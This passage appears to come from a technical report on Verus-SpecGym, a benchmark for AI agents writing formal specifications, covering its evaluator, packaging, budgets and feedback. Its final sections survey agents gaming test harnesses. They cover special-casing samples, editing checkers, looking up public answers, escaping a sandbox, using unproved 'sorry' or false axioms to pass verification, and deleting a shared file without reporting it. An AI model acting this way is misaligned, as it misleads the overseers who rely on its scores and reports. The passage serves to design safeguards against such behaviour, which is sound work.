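Verus-SpecGym tries proof first and then execution. For example, in the sample test for problem 1197D, the array is [2, −4, 15, −3, 4, 8, 3], with m = 3 and k = 10, and the correct answer is 7. Suppose the agent has written the faithful three-condition postcondition from the section on converting problems.

The evaluator first tries to prove acceptance. It makes a copy of the agent's file and inserts the test case and an assertion, here in simplified form:

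```
let x: ExecIn1 = ...;  // the array above, with its length, m and k
let y: ExecOut = ...;  // the answer 7
assert(post_spec(x.deep_view(), y.deep_view()));
```

`ExecIn1` and `ExecOut` are ordinary Rust types, and `deep_view()` converts their values into the types that the specification uses. If Verus verifies the file, the specification accepts the test. To verify it, Z3 has to unfold the recursive function that adds up the elements, show that none of the 28 non-empty subarrays has a sum greater than 7, and find one whose sum is exactly 7. Z3 may fail to do this.

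Next, the evaluator tries to prove that the specification rejects the test, using a second file that asserts `!post_spec(...)`. Verus cannot verify this file because the specification accepts the test. In other cases, this step can confirm that a wrong specification caused the failure to prove acceptance. If the agent had mistakenly required a negative answer, for example, Verus would easily prove that the specification rejects 7, which would show that the specification is wrong.

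Both proofs are inconclusive, so the evaluator compiles the specification into a Rust function, `exec_post_spec`, and calls it with the same values. The function loops through the 28 subarrays and returns true. The test case has a correct output, so a result of true means the specification passes.

Every test ends in one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | Valid input or correct output | Invalid input or incorrect output |
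|---|---|---|
| Proof of acceptance | pass | fail |
| Proof of rejection | fail | pass |
| Execution returns true | pass | fail |
| Execution returns false | fail | pass |
| Compile or syntax error | fail | fail |
| Execution crashes, times out or runs out of memory | fail | fail |

Unlike in Coins, a failed proof does not count against a specification that can run. Agarwal and colleagues found that execution decided a large share of the postcondition tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, while proof decided a smaller share. Proof did better on valid inputs, where many conditions are simple limits such as 1 ≤ m ≤ 10. For the weaker models, compile errors often ended the process before either method could decide the test.

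### Turning a formula into a loop

The compiled version comes from Verus' `exec_spec` macro, which generates code when the program compiles. According to Verus' *Producing executable code from spec functions with the exec_spec! macro*, programmers sometimes need the same simple function both as a specification and as ordinary code, with a proof that the two agree. The macro lets them write only the specification.

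The condition that k does not occur in the array looks like this in a form that the macro supports:

```
forall |i: usize| 0 <= i < in1.n ==> in1.arr[i as int] != in1.k
```

The macro turns it into roughly this:

```
let mut res = true;
let mut i = 0;
while i < in1.n {
    if !(in1.arr[i] != in1.k) { res = false; break; }
    i += 1;
}
```

The loop stops at the first counterexample. For "there exists", the result would start as false and the loop would stop at the first example. Both loops work only because i has a lower and an upper limit.

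A quantifier with several variables becomes nested loops. Verus' *Macro exec_spec_unverified* requires each variable to be a fixed-size integer or a character and to have its own limits, which may depend on earlier variables. For example, `0 <= l < n && l <= r < n` expresses "every l ≤ r" in problem 1197D. The faithful precondition for the search problem in the first section would not compile, because it uses Verus' unbounded type `int` and writes the limits for both variables as the single chain `0 <= i < j < in1.n`. An agent has to use `usize` variables and the limits `0 <= i < in1.n && i < j < in1.n` instead, which doesn't change the meaning.

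The original macro handled only simple types, basic operations on sequences, and quantifiers over one variable. This was not enough for many contest problems, so Agarwal and colleagues extended it.

| Specification type | Compiled Rust type | Examples of supported operations |
|---|---|---|
| `Seq` (sequence) | `Vec` | length, indexing, subrange, contains |
| `Set` | `HashSet` | contains, insert, union, difference |
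| `Multiset` (a set that counts repeats) | a type based on `HashMap` | count, add, subtract |
| `Map` | `HashMap` | look up, insert, remove |
| `SpecString` | `String` | length, indexing, equality |

Ordinary arithmetic, if-expressions, recursion and user-defined types also work. Multisets can express conditions such as "the output is a rearrangement of the input" as an equality between two multisets.

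A specification still cannot quantify over sequences, because no loop could run through all of them. This affects problems that ask whether a solution exists. In problem 1051B, the answer "NO" is correct if the integers from l to r cannot be divided into pairs whose members have no common factor greater than 1. The direct translation begins "for all pairings", which the macro does not support. GPT-5.3-Codex avoided the difficulty by requiring "YES" for every input. This part of its postcondition was right, because the problem guarantees an even number of integers, and neighbouring integers such as 8 and 9 never share a factor greater than 1. But the problem statement doesn't say that a pairing always exists, so writing this part of the specification required some knowledge of the solution.

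Verus has two versions of the macro. The one described in Verus' *Macro exec_spec_verified* also generates a proof that the compiled function always returns the same result as the specification. Agarwal and colleagues use the version without the proof. Both produce the same code, but the automatic proof sometimes fails even when that code is correct, with confusing error messages. A benchmark that required the proof would again fail good specifications because of a weak prover.

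The drawback is that everyone has to trust the translation, because a mistake in the macro could cause a wrong verdict on a test without any warning. However, the version with proofs also relies on unverified translations for some operations, including most of those on maps, sets and multisets, so omitting the proofs loses less assurance than it might seem.

### When the program and the formula disagree

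The equivalence proof would also have ruled out overflow, infinite loops and illegal operations such as reading past the end of an array. Without it, these errors can occur when the evaluator runs the compiled specification, causing a timeout or a panic (Rust's term for a run-time error that stops the program). The evaluator then has no verdict, and the specification fails the test even if the formula is faithful.

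Overflow occurs because arithmetic in a Verus specification has no upper limit, while a 64-bit integer can only hold values up to about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. The numbers in problem 1051B go up to 10¹⁸. An agent could define "no common factor" by requiring the least common multiple of a and b to equal a × b. This is correct, but the product can reach 10³⁶, so the compiled version would panic on large inputs. Converting the numbers to 128-bit integers, which go up to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, would prevent the overflow.

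Even the order of conditions can matter when a specification is compiled and run, although "A and B" means the same as "B and A" in logic. Suppose a postcondition for the search problem first requires the array to contain k at position `pos` and then requires `pos` to lie within the array. For a five-element array and the incorrect output 7, the formula is false because 7 is outside the array. But the compiled program evaluates the conditions from left to right, so it tries to read position 7 and panics. If the bounds check came first, the program would return false without reading the array.

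The proof step protects the agent here because Verus can easily prove that 7 is not less than 5, so the evaluator records a rejection without running the program. Proving and running have different weaknesses, and a faithful specification fails a test only if neither gives the correct result. This is most likely when a formula is hard to prove and also slow or fragile to run.

### The cost of checking every pair

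The most natural definition of a sorted array says that for every i < j, the element at position i is no larger than the one at position j. Agarwal and colleagues use a definition over all pairs in their own example of verified code. For an array of 200,000 elements, this takes

200,000 × 199,999 / 2 ≈ 20 billion

comparisons. Comparing each element only with its neighbour takes 199,999. At a billion comparisons per second, that is the difference between 20 seconds and a fifth of a millisecond. The two definitions are equivalent, because if each element is no larger than the next, it is no larger than any later one.

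The all-pairs definition is easier to use in a proof, though. Verifying the binary search in that example requires showing, from one comparison in the middle, that all the elements to the left are also too small. This follows directly from the all-pairs definition. With the neighbour definition, someone first has to prove by induction that the order extends to distant elements, which SMT solvers usually don't do by themselves. The neighbour definition, although faster, is therefore worse for a programmer who later wants to verify code against it, unless it comes with that proof.

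The postcondition for problem 1197D takes far more computation to check. An array of length n has n(n + 1)/2 non-empty subarrays, and summing each one from scratch takes n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 steps in total. That is 84 steps for the sample test, where n = 7, but about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ steps for the maximum n of 300,000, which would take about 52 days at a billion steps per second.

A real specification can be slow in less obvious ways. For problem 1027C, GPT-5.3-Codex defined a valid rectangle by saying that there are two side lengths x and y, each from 1 to 10,000, that fit both the sticks and the output. The compiled version tries these pairs in order. If the output is a rectangle with sides 9 and 15, the search stops after about 80,000 pairs, but if no pair fits, it goes through all 100 million. The agent could have read the side lengths directly from the output.

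The benchmark's tests are less demanding than the official limits suggest, because the conversion dropped many of the largest inputs. As a result, many direct but inefficient specifications do not time out.

### Specifications that compute the answer

An agent trying to avoid timeouts could make the 1197D postcondition faster by storing running totals of the array. It can then get the sum of any subarray with one subtraction, which reduces the work to about 45 billion steps. To reduce it much further, the agent needs the algorithm that contestants use, which finds the best subarray ending at each position and takes about 3 million steps in total. The postcondition then only checks that the answer equals the result of this algorithm, so the agent has written a solver.

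This is possible whenever each input has exactly one correct output, as in 489 of the 581 problems. If the algorithm is correct, the specification accepts exactly the same outputs as the three conditions, so no test can distinguish them. For the other 92 problems, a postcondition of this form would reject every correct output except the one the algorithm returns.

A specification that is really a solver is harder for a person to review. A person can compare the three conditions with the problem statement line by line, but to check the algorithm they would have to work out why it finds the maximum, which is the kind of reasoning that verification was supposed to make unnecessary. If the same model later writes the program, it may repeat the algorithm along with any mistake in it, and the verifier will confirm that the program matches the specification.

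The pressure varies by problem. In problem 1051B, checking a proposed pairing is easy and does not require finding one. But when a problem asks for a maximum or a total, a direct check has to go through all the possibilities. In problem 2074D, for instance, the output is the number of grid points covered by a set of circles. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote postconditions that calculate this number, by different methods, and only Claude's passed. Calculating it seems reasonable, because the problem statement defines the answer as a count.

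The agent's instructions are mixed on whether a specification should compute the answer. They state that the agent is not implementing a solver, but they also ask for specifications that are friendly to both the SMT solver and execution. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many submissions compute the answer. Some indirect evidence suggests that agents don't simply translate a working solution. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote wrong specifications for many single-answer problems that it could solve in Python, where a correct translation would have produced a faithful postcondition. But some of those failures may come from the precondition, and translation isn't trivial, since specification functions can't contain loops and the agent has to use recursion instead.

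A benchmark could reduce the pressure by letting agents submit a readable specification together with a fast checker and a proof that the two agree. The tests would run on the checker, and people would read the specification. This would bring back the need for proofs, but only one per problem instead of one per test. That looks much more practical now than it would have in 2025, because provers have improved so much since Coins.

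### How high a score is possible

A benchmark that requires executable specifications could contain tasks that no agent can solve, for example because the natural postcondition can't be compiled or is too slow to run. Agarwal and colleagues found that for at least 86% of the problems (about 500 of 581), at least one tested model wrote a specification that compiled and passed every test.

The highest possible score is therefore at least 86%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.8% was at least eight percentage points below it. Nobody knows how many of the remaining tasks are solvable. Some may have been too hard for models from early 2026, in which case newer models will solve them and raise the known minimum. Others may be unsolvable because of a wrong label, a faulty parser or a condition that `exec_spec` cannot handle.

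The 86% pools the successes of several models, and the specifications behind it have passed the tests, but no one has proved them faithful. It does rule out the situation in Coins, where the experts' own specifications scored 30.49%, so a model's low score was weak evidence about the quality of its work. To learn more about the roughly 80 unsolved tasks, experts could write specifications for a sample of them. If even careful specifications failed the tests, the benchmark would probably be at fault, and the failing test case would help locate the problem.

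## Packaging the task and returning verifier feedback

An agent can understand a contest problem and still fail because it does not know how to write a quantifier that `exec_spec` will compile. Agarwal and colleagues wanted failures to reflect the difficulty of writing specifications rather than unfamiliarity with Verus, so they gave the agent a lot of reference material and a command that checks its work on a few sample tests.

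### Inside the container

The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, where it can edit files and run shell commands.

| What the agent finds | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Problem statement | The Codeforces text that the specification has to match |
| `solve.rs` | The skeleton that the agent fills in and submits |
| Three sample tests | Examples of the data, as contest text and as typed values |
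| Worked example | A completed specification for a different problem, with its problem statement |
| Verus documentation | Guides, including one for `exec_spec`, and solved exercises |
| Verus source code | Includes the code of the `exec_spec` macro, which shows what it can translate |
| Copy of the evaluator's source code | Shows how the evaluator reaches a verdict on a test |
| `verus_gym_specgen_check` | Runs the current `solve.rs` on the sample tests |
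| Submit tool | Ends the attempt |

Verus experts wrote the prompt. It explains soundness and completeness, lists the parts of `solve.rs` that the agent may change, and suggests writing the precondition before the postcondition. It also warns that the worked example may be incomplete or imperfect, so the agent should copy its format but not rely on it to decide what the specification should require.

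The agent can edit its copy of the evaluator, but this doesn't affect the score because the check command runs from a separate installation.

### What Harbor standardises

Verus-SpecGym works with Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers. Its developers also created Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line terminal. Harbor's *Overview* defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script, stored in a directory with a fixed layout:

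```
instruction.md    the prompt
task.toml         time limits, processors, memory, user accounts
environment/      how to build the container
solution/         a reference solution (optional)
tests/test.sh     the script that scores the attempt
```

The test script can do anything as long as it writes a number to a particular file. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, the number is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, but a script can also record several numbers under different names. A specification benchmark could therefore report the share of tests passed in each bucket alongside the overall result.

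Harbor copies the `tests` folder into the container at run time. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains that task developers using the older Terminal-Bench format sometimes copied the tests into the container image by accident. In a specification benchmark, this mistake would expose every hidden case to the agent. Harbor can also run the tests in a separate sandbox that receives only the files named in the task.

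With a common format, a benchmark's developers don't have to write separate code for each agent. Harbor supports most popular coding agents and several cloud services that run many containers at once. An attempt can take many rounds, and running attempts in parallel is the main way to finish sooner. Other software can also use the same directories. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes how a training library starts a task's container, gives the model the instruction, and runs the scoring script once after the attempt to get a reward.

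If a task includes a reference solution, Harbor can run it to check that the package works. This is awkward for Verus-SpecBench, which was designed to avoid reference specifications. For at least 86% of the problems, a model's specification that passed every test could serve as the reference solution. Running it would reveal a broken container or test script but would not show that the tests are right.

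The format leaves some settings to whoever runs the benchmark, so two laboratories can run the same package under different conditions. Harbor's job settings include a multiplier for the time limits. Harbor's *Managing Resources* lists several ways to treat the processor and memory figures, such as enforcing them as a hard ceiling, reserving that amount without a ceiling, or ignoring them. On a slower machine, the solver may time out on a proof it would otherwise have found, and a compiled specification may not finish. Published scores should include these settings and the package version.

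### Equal budgets, unequal numbers of attempts

In the Verus-SpecGym experiments, each agent could spend up to $2.50, run for up to 75 minutes and call the model up to 400 times per problem. An attempt ended when the agent submitted its specification or reached one of these limits. The container had 4 processors and 8 GB of memory.

To use all 400 calls, an agent must average at most about 11 seconds and 0.6 cents per call. A slower or more expensive model gets fewer chances to revise its work. Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons why the number of calls can differ between models with the same budget.

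One is latency, the time the provider takes to return a response. If a round of thinking, editing and checking takes 10 seconds, 75 minutes would allow 450 rounds, so the limit on calls applies first. At 45 seconds per round, time runs out after 100 rounds. The delay may come from a busy server and have nothing to do with the model's ability.

The other is the price of repeated text. An agent normally sends the model the whole conversation so far with every call. Providers can store the part they have already processed in a prompt cache and charge less for it when it is sent again. Discounts and storage times vary.

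Some invented prices show how much this can matter. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) to the conversation, and input costs $2 per million tokens. If output is free and there is no cache, n rounds cost

$0.002 × n(n + 1)

because every round pays for all the earlier ones again. The $2.50 runs out after 34 rounds. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the total is

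$0.0002 × (n² + 19n)

and the same budget lasts for 102 rounds. The model and its answers are the same in both cases, but with the cache it gets three times as many rounds.

A specification that is slow to verify can also cost more money. If Verus spends several minutes on a difficult proof, the provider may delete the stored conversation before the next call, which is then charged at full price.

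A dollar limit is still a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know what a given sum will buy. It is less suitable for comparing models' abilities, and the results go out of date when prices change. If a provider halves its price, the same model gets more rounds and may score higher. Also reporting the score after a fixed number of checks would help separate ability from price.

### One round of feedback

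The search problem from the first section can illustrate a feedback cycle. Suppose the sample tests include the valid input [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 20, and the agent's first precondition contains this line:

```
forall |i: int, j: int|
    0 <= i < j < in1.n ==> in1.arr[i] < in1.arr[j]
```

The agent runs the check command. The macro does not support this form of quantifier, so the file fails before any test can run. The agent looks up the supported form in the guide and writes:

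```
forall |i: usize, j: usize|
    0 <= i < in1.n && i < j < in1.n
    ==> in1.arr[i as int] < in1.arr[j as int]
```

The file now compiles, but the specification rejects the sample input. The check command writes a summary in plain English, and for each failing test it saves the generated Rust file and Verus's output. The agent sees that the array contains 20 three times, realises that "sorted" allows repeats, and changes the last `<` to `<=`. The next check succeeds.

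This example includes a syntax error and a misclassified case. The agent may also get an unproved assertion, which calls for a different response.

| Failure | What the agent can conclude | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax or compile error | Verus or the macro cannot process the file | Rewrite the condition in a supported form |
| Unproved assertion | The solver did not find a proof, and the condition may still be right | Add a proof helper, or make sure the condition can run |
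| Misclassified case | The specification gives the wrong answer on a known example | Change what the specification means |

A syntax error usually points to a line, but it doesn't show whether the specification matches the problem. An agent can use most of its budget fixing such errors and still not have discovered that it misunderstood the problem.

Unproved assertions are the easiest verifier results to misread. An agent that assumes the specification is wrong might remove a correct condition because the remaining formula is easier to prove. The agent should first try to prove the assertion's negation in Verus, or run the compiled specification on the same values.

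A misclassified case is more useful because the agent can compare its values with the problem statement. But a correct specification should accept every visible test case in Verus-SpecGym, so a misclassified one can only show that the agent's specification is too strong.

### Three tests, all to accept

The three visible tests come from the buckets of valid inputs and correct outputs, so a specification whose two functions always return true passes all of them. The prompt warns that such a specification will almost certainly fail the hidden tests, and a capable agent is unlikely to submit it. Less obviously, every misclassified sample pushes the agent to loosen its specification. In the example above, the agent changed `<` to `<=`. It could have deleted the whole condition and still passed the check, even though the precondition would then accept unsorted arrays.

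The hidden tests measure how often a specification that accepts everything it should also accepts something it should reject. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid case on 76.6% of the problems but passed the complete test set on only 57.8%, so about a quarter of the specifications that accepted every valid case also accepted an invalid one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 82.4% and 77.8%, so only about one in eighteen did. Both models had the same kind of visible tests, and no agent saw negative examples. Gemini's result therefore shows that an agent can often work out from the problem statement what to exclude, but these figures don't measure how much visible negative examples would have helped.

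Hiding the negative examples makes sense because a contest statement normally shows only correct outputs, and working out what to reject is a large part of writing a specification. A single well-chosen example can give away the difficult part. In problem 1027C, the list of 100 different sticks would point the agent to the guarantee that Kimi K2.6 omitted.

Negative examples are also scarce. If a problem has only five invalid inputs, showing the agent two leaves three to test whether it understood the general rule or merely excluded the examples it saw.

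But hiding them makes the task less like ordinary development in one respect. Someone who wants a specification for existing software can often describe a wrong result, perhaps from a bug report, and can answer questions about specific cases, whereas an agent in Verus-SpecGym has no one to ask.

The agent can still write its own negative tests. For the search problem, it could copy a sample, change the correct output from 1 to 3, and assert that `post_spec` rejects it. This takes time and money, and the agent has to decide that 3 is wrong. If it has overlooked the word "leftmost", it may regard 3 as another correct answer and never write the test.

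One compromise would be to show the agent a few altered outputs, which are easy to make, and keep the scarce hacks hidden for the final evaluation. For their Java specifications, Misu and colleagues instead show the agent how well it does on a separate set of tests, including altered outputs, but not which tests it fails.

### Better files and better specifications

Access to a compiler or verifier clearly helps agents write files that compile, but it may not help them specify more of the right properties. *VeriBench*, from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, reports these two outcomes separately. The benchmark has 884 Python programs, each paired with a Lean file that contains an implementation, tests, preconditions and theorems. An agent receives the Python program and has to write a Lean file with the same components.

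The results include Claude Sonnet 4.6 both as a baseline and inside Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands. The launch post does not define the baseline, but it was presumably the model without Claude Code's tools.

| Measure | Baseline | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Files that compile | 31.0% | 100% |
| Theorems without a proof placeholder | 28.2% | 11.4% |
| Coverage of the reference theorems | 10.5% | 9.8% |

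Every file from Claude Code compiled, but coverage of the reference theorems stayed about the same, and the share of theorems without placeholders fell. The placeholder is Lean's `sorry`, which takes the place of a missing proof and lets the file compile. One of the benchmark's examples is a file that defines addition correctly, passes two tests and states that addition is commutative, with `sorry` as the proof. The share may have fallen because an agent that mainly tries to make the file compile can use `sorry` instead of writing a proof.

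The coverage figures are approximate because an LLM judge estimated them. In a separate check, ratings by GPT-5.3-Codex correlated with human ratings at about 0.61. A gap of 0.7 percentage points between two such estimates is weak evidence of a real difference, but an improvement comparable to the one in compiling would very likely have shown up.

A rough comparison of two Verus benchmarks also suggests that feedback removes many syntax errors. In VeriContest, where GPT-5.5 could not run Verus, syntax errors caused about 72% of its failures. In Verus-SpecBench, GPT-5.3-Codex could run the check command, and only 22% of its failed specifications did not compile. The models and problems differ, so feedback probably explains only part of the gap. Specifications from the weaker open models often failed to compile even with feedback.

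Misu and colleagues tested whether verifier feedback could improve the prompt itself. They used GEPA, a tool in which an LLM reads failed attempts and rewrites the prompt. GPT-4o wrote the specifications, and each one scored 1 if it verified, 0.3 if it had one verification error, 0.1 if it had more, and 0 if it had a syntax error.

On SpecGenBench, a collection of Java methods, rewriting the plainest prompt raised the share of specifications that verified from 39.8% to 46.6%. On FormalBench, another such collection, the share hardly changed (17.8% before, 18.6% after). But no rewritten prompt did better than the best handwritten one. The scoring also gave full marks to a postcondition that is always true, so it did not steer the search toward stronger specifications.

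In a later experiment, Misu and colleagues also gave agents feedback on the strength of their specifications. All the agents could call the verifier, and in half of the runs they could also call a command that returned the four Spec-Harness scores, one for each way in which a specification can be too strong or too weak. Each agent had ten tool calls per task. The table shows the results with and without the extra command on 120 tasks from each collection. A specification counts as adequate if it verifies and reaches 0.75 on both postcondition scores, measured on tests that the agent's feedback did not use.

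| Agent | Collection | Verified | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | SpecGenBench | 86% → 74% | 52% → 62% |
| Codex (GPT-6.1 Sol) | SpecGenBench | 88% → 88% | 60% → 75% |
| VeriAct (GPT-6.1 Sol) | SpecGenBench | 90% → 88% | 57% → 63% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | FormalBench | 68% → 45% | 23% → 28% |
| Codex (GPT-6.1 Sol) | FormalBench | 74% → 69% | 25% → 41% |
| VeriAct (GPT-6.1 Sol) | FormalBench | 87% → 68% | 25% → 28% |

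Misu and colleagues built an agent called VeriAct for this purpose. The share of adequate specifications rose in all six comparisons, but in most, fewer specifications verified. The increase was statistically significant for Codex on both collections and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. The other three increases were small enough to be due to chance, and each agent attempted each task only once.

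A stronger postcondition is harder to prove, which probably explains most of the fall in verification. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that reached the target on the feedback tests but did not verify. Verus-SpecBench doesn't have this trade-off because the agent does not have to prove a program correct.

With the extra feedback, tasks took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long, even though agents used the scoring command only 1.3 to 2.3 times per task on average. A slow agent might lose some of the benefit under a 75-minute limit.

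Part of the gain may also come from having a clear target. The agents with the extra command knew to submit once both postcondition scores reached 0.75, while the others had to decide when a specification was good enough. Telling both groups the target but showing only one group its scores would separate the two effects.

The result is still the best evidence that information about weakness helps, and the agents saw no failed tests. It may not carry over fully to Verus-SpecGym, because the Java agents could read the code they were describing. An agent with only a problem statement has less information to help it fix a postcondition that scores as too weak. Verus-SpecGym could test this directly by running the same agents with and without a score on a small, separate set of negative examples.

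## Keeping agents from gaming the test harness

An agent games a benchmark when it raises its score by exploiting the tests or the harness, without writing a faithful specification. The harness consists of the programs and files that run the agent, test its submission and compute the score.

Most wrong specifications are honest errors. In the search problem, an agent may overlook the word "leftmost" and accept any position holding k. It may also overfit to the visible tests, for example by concluding that negative numbers are invalid because the three sample arrays contain only positive ones. In both cases, the agent is still trying to specify the problem. An agent games the harness if its formula rejects one of the samples and it adds an exception for that exact array instead of correcting the formula.

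The submitted file doesn't always show whether an agent made a mistake or exploited a gap in the tests. For problem 1197D, a precondition can omit the condition on the array's length without failing any hidden test. An agent that forgot the condition would submit the same file as one that worked out that no test covers it and left it out.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. This definition does not depend on intent. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, divides cheating into two kinds, and a specification benchmark is vulnerable to both. In "solution contamination", the agent finds information it was not supposed to have, such as a published answer. In "grader gaming", it submits something that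 scores well without doing the task.

### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The tracker and a report on it, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), give these rates:

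| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two Google models' cheating rates differ almost eightfold, so a developer's name doesn't reliably indicate how often a particular model cheats. A model with a low average can also cheat often in one scenario. For example, a model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%.

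Gray Swan counts other misbehavior as well as attempts to fool a grader. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A model's rate of misbehavior on such tasks may differ a lot from its rate on a benchmark where the main temptation is to game a test suite.

AISI looked at cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to find a secret string inside a simulated system. An LLM monitor read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. All five models made such attempts, and *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts whether or not they worked, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was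 and how often it tried to cheat.

In CAISI's logs, which cover models from 2025 and earlier, successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests on 5 of 498 tasks with code that did not properly fix the bug. CAISI found no such case for the other four models. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

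Agents seem especially likely to cheat when a task is impossible. *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a course project, gave four models a simple sorting task in 24 scenarios that varied the threats, difficulty and instructions. When the task was impossible, the agents often tampered with the evaluation, sometimes even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. The most extreme case in AISI's study also involved an impossible task, which the institute had accidentally misconfigured. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

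Some of the unsolved tasks in Verus-SpecBench may be unsolvable, which could tempt agents to game the test harness. An agent would notice a visible sample that no faithful specification could pass, though not a wrong label on a hidden test. Developers can reduce the temptation by making sure that at least one good specification passes the samples for every problem.

No published study appears to have measured how often agents game specification-writing tasks. Agarwal and colleagues report no such rate for Verus-SpecGym, although the agent logs they published could be used to start measuring one. The closest resource is TrojanSpec-Bench, a set of 1,024 examples for testing detectors. *SpecGuard* (Zeeshan, 2026) provides it along with a demonstration. The examples include deliberately unfaithful specifications that a verifier accepts and that look right to a reader. They can be used to measure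 how well a detector works, but not how often an agent would write such a specification unprompted.

### Weak points and safeguards

| Weak point | Safeguard | In the Verus-SpecGym paper |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the visible samples | Hidden tests | Yes |
| Editing the checker | A trusted copy outside the workspace | Yes |
| Changing fixed types or check functions | A shape check that rejects the file | Yes |
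| Looking up public tests | Network limits | No mention |
| Relying on statements without proof | Screening the submitted file | No mention |
| Contradictory proofs | Comparing acceptance and rejection | No outcome for this case |

The last column describes the paper only. The benchmark's code is public, and it may contain safeguards that the paper leaves out.

Hidden tests make special-casing almost useless. An exception for one sample array helps only with that array, and each problem has more than 200 other tests on average. Agents also see in the prompt that hidden tests exist and that they should work from the problem statement.

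Agents often try to edit the checker, but this usually fails. CAISI found agents rewriting the tests on SWE-bench Verified to change expected outputs or skip failing cases. These edits didn't work because the harness restores the original tests before grading. Verus-SpecGym guards against tampering by keeping the check command in a separate installation, but this works only if the agent can't write there. It is safer to compute the final score in a new container that receives only `solve.rs`. Agarwal and colleagues don't describe where the final scoring runs.

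The shape check protects the parts of `solve.rs` that define the test. If an agent could change the function that checks incorrect outputs, it could reverse the assertion and pass with a postcondition that accepts everything.

A shape check is weaker against additions. Agents are allowed to add helper functions and imports, which they need for any substantial specification, but these can change the meaning of lines the agent didn't touch. A stricter harness would start from a clean skeleton of its own, copy in only the functions the agent is allowed to write, and accept imports only from a fixed list.

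Verus-SpecBench is more vulnerable to gaming than a private benchmark because anyone can read Codeforces tests and hacks online. An agent that finds them during the evaluation can fit its specification to them, even if they were not in its training data. CAISI documented the same behaviour on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. GPT-5 solved tasks three times by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and o3 did so once.

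The obvious safeguard is to cut off network access, which CAISI had left on so that agents could install software. A Verus-SpecGym container already includes Verus, its documentation and worked examples, so the agent needs little else beyond a connection to its model. The paper doesn't mention whether the containers had internet access in the experiments. The limits also have to hold when an agent tries to get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's report.

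Answers can leak even without network access. CAISI found that it had accidentally left a Cybench solution in a configuration file that agents could read. A developer can guard against this by searching the finished container for text from the hidden tests.

### Statements accepted without proof

Placeholders for missing proofs, such as Lean's `sorry`, are useful in a draft. Bursuc and colleagues, for example, publish task files that contain `sorry` or an assumption of `false` where proofs and code are missing. But in a finished submission, an unproved statement can make the verifier's approval meaningless.

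The solver, Z3, looks for a counterexample to an assertion only among values that satisfy all the known facts. If those facts include 0 = 1, stated without proof, no values satisfy them, so Z3 finds no counterexample, whatever the assertion is. Verus would then confirm that `post_spec` rejects position 3 in the array with three 20s, even if the body of `post_spec` were `true`.

In Verus-SpecGym, an unproved statement could enter through the proof helpers. Each check function calls a helper just before its assertion, and the verifier then accepts the helper's guarantee as fact without rechecking the proof behind it at each call. If any step behind a guarantee lacks a proof, the guarantee may be false, so the harness has to examine everything the helpers depend on.

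The effect of an unproved false statement on the score depends on how the evaluator decides whether a test passes, which Agarwal and colleagues describe in two ways. According to the agent's instructions, a test passes if Verus proves the expected assertion, so a false statement that affected every check would make all the tests pass. In the paper's decision tree, the evaluator checks for acceptance first, so the same statement would count as acceptance of every test, and the specification would fail on the invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. This order is not a dependable defence, because an unproved statement may affect only some checks.

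Screening can start with a search for the keywords that introduce unproved statements. This search can miss some of the ways a verifier lets users skip a proof, and it may flag a keyword that appears harmlessly in a comment. It is better to inspect the file after the verifier has parsed it and reject anything the verifier accepted without proof. Lean makes this fairly easy because it can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

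VeriBench also gives partial credit for unproved statements. In an example from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, a file that states the correctness of an addition function but leaves the proof as `sorry` scores 0.26, and a file that proves it scores 0.82. Partial credit makes sense there because a theorem without a proof still shows the intended guarantee. In Verus-SpecGym, however, whether the tests pass depends on the proofs, so an unproved statement should disqualify the file.

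Another option is to run the compiled specification first. Proofs have no effect on the compiled program, so a false statement in a helper can't change its result. The evaluator would then need the helpers only when the program crashes or times out on a test, and a reviewer would have far fewer proofs to inspect. This would take longer for specifications that are easy to prove but slow to run.

### When acceptance and rejection both verify

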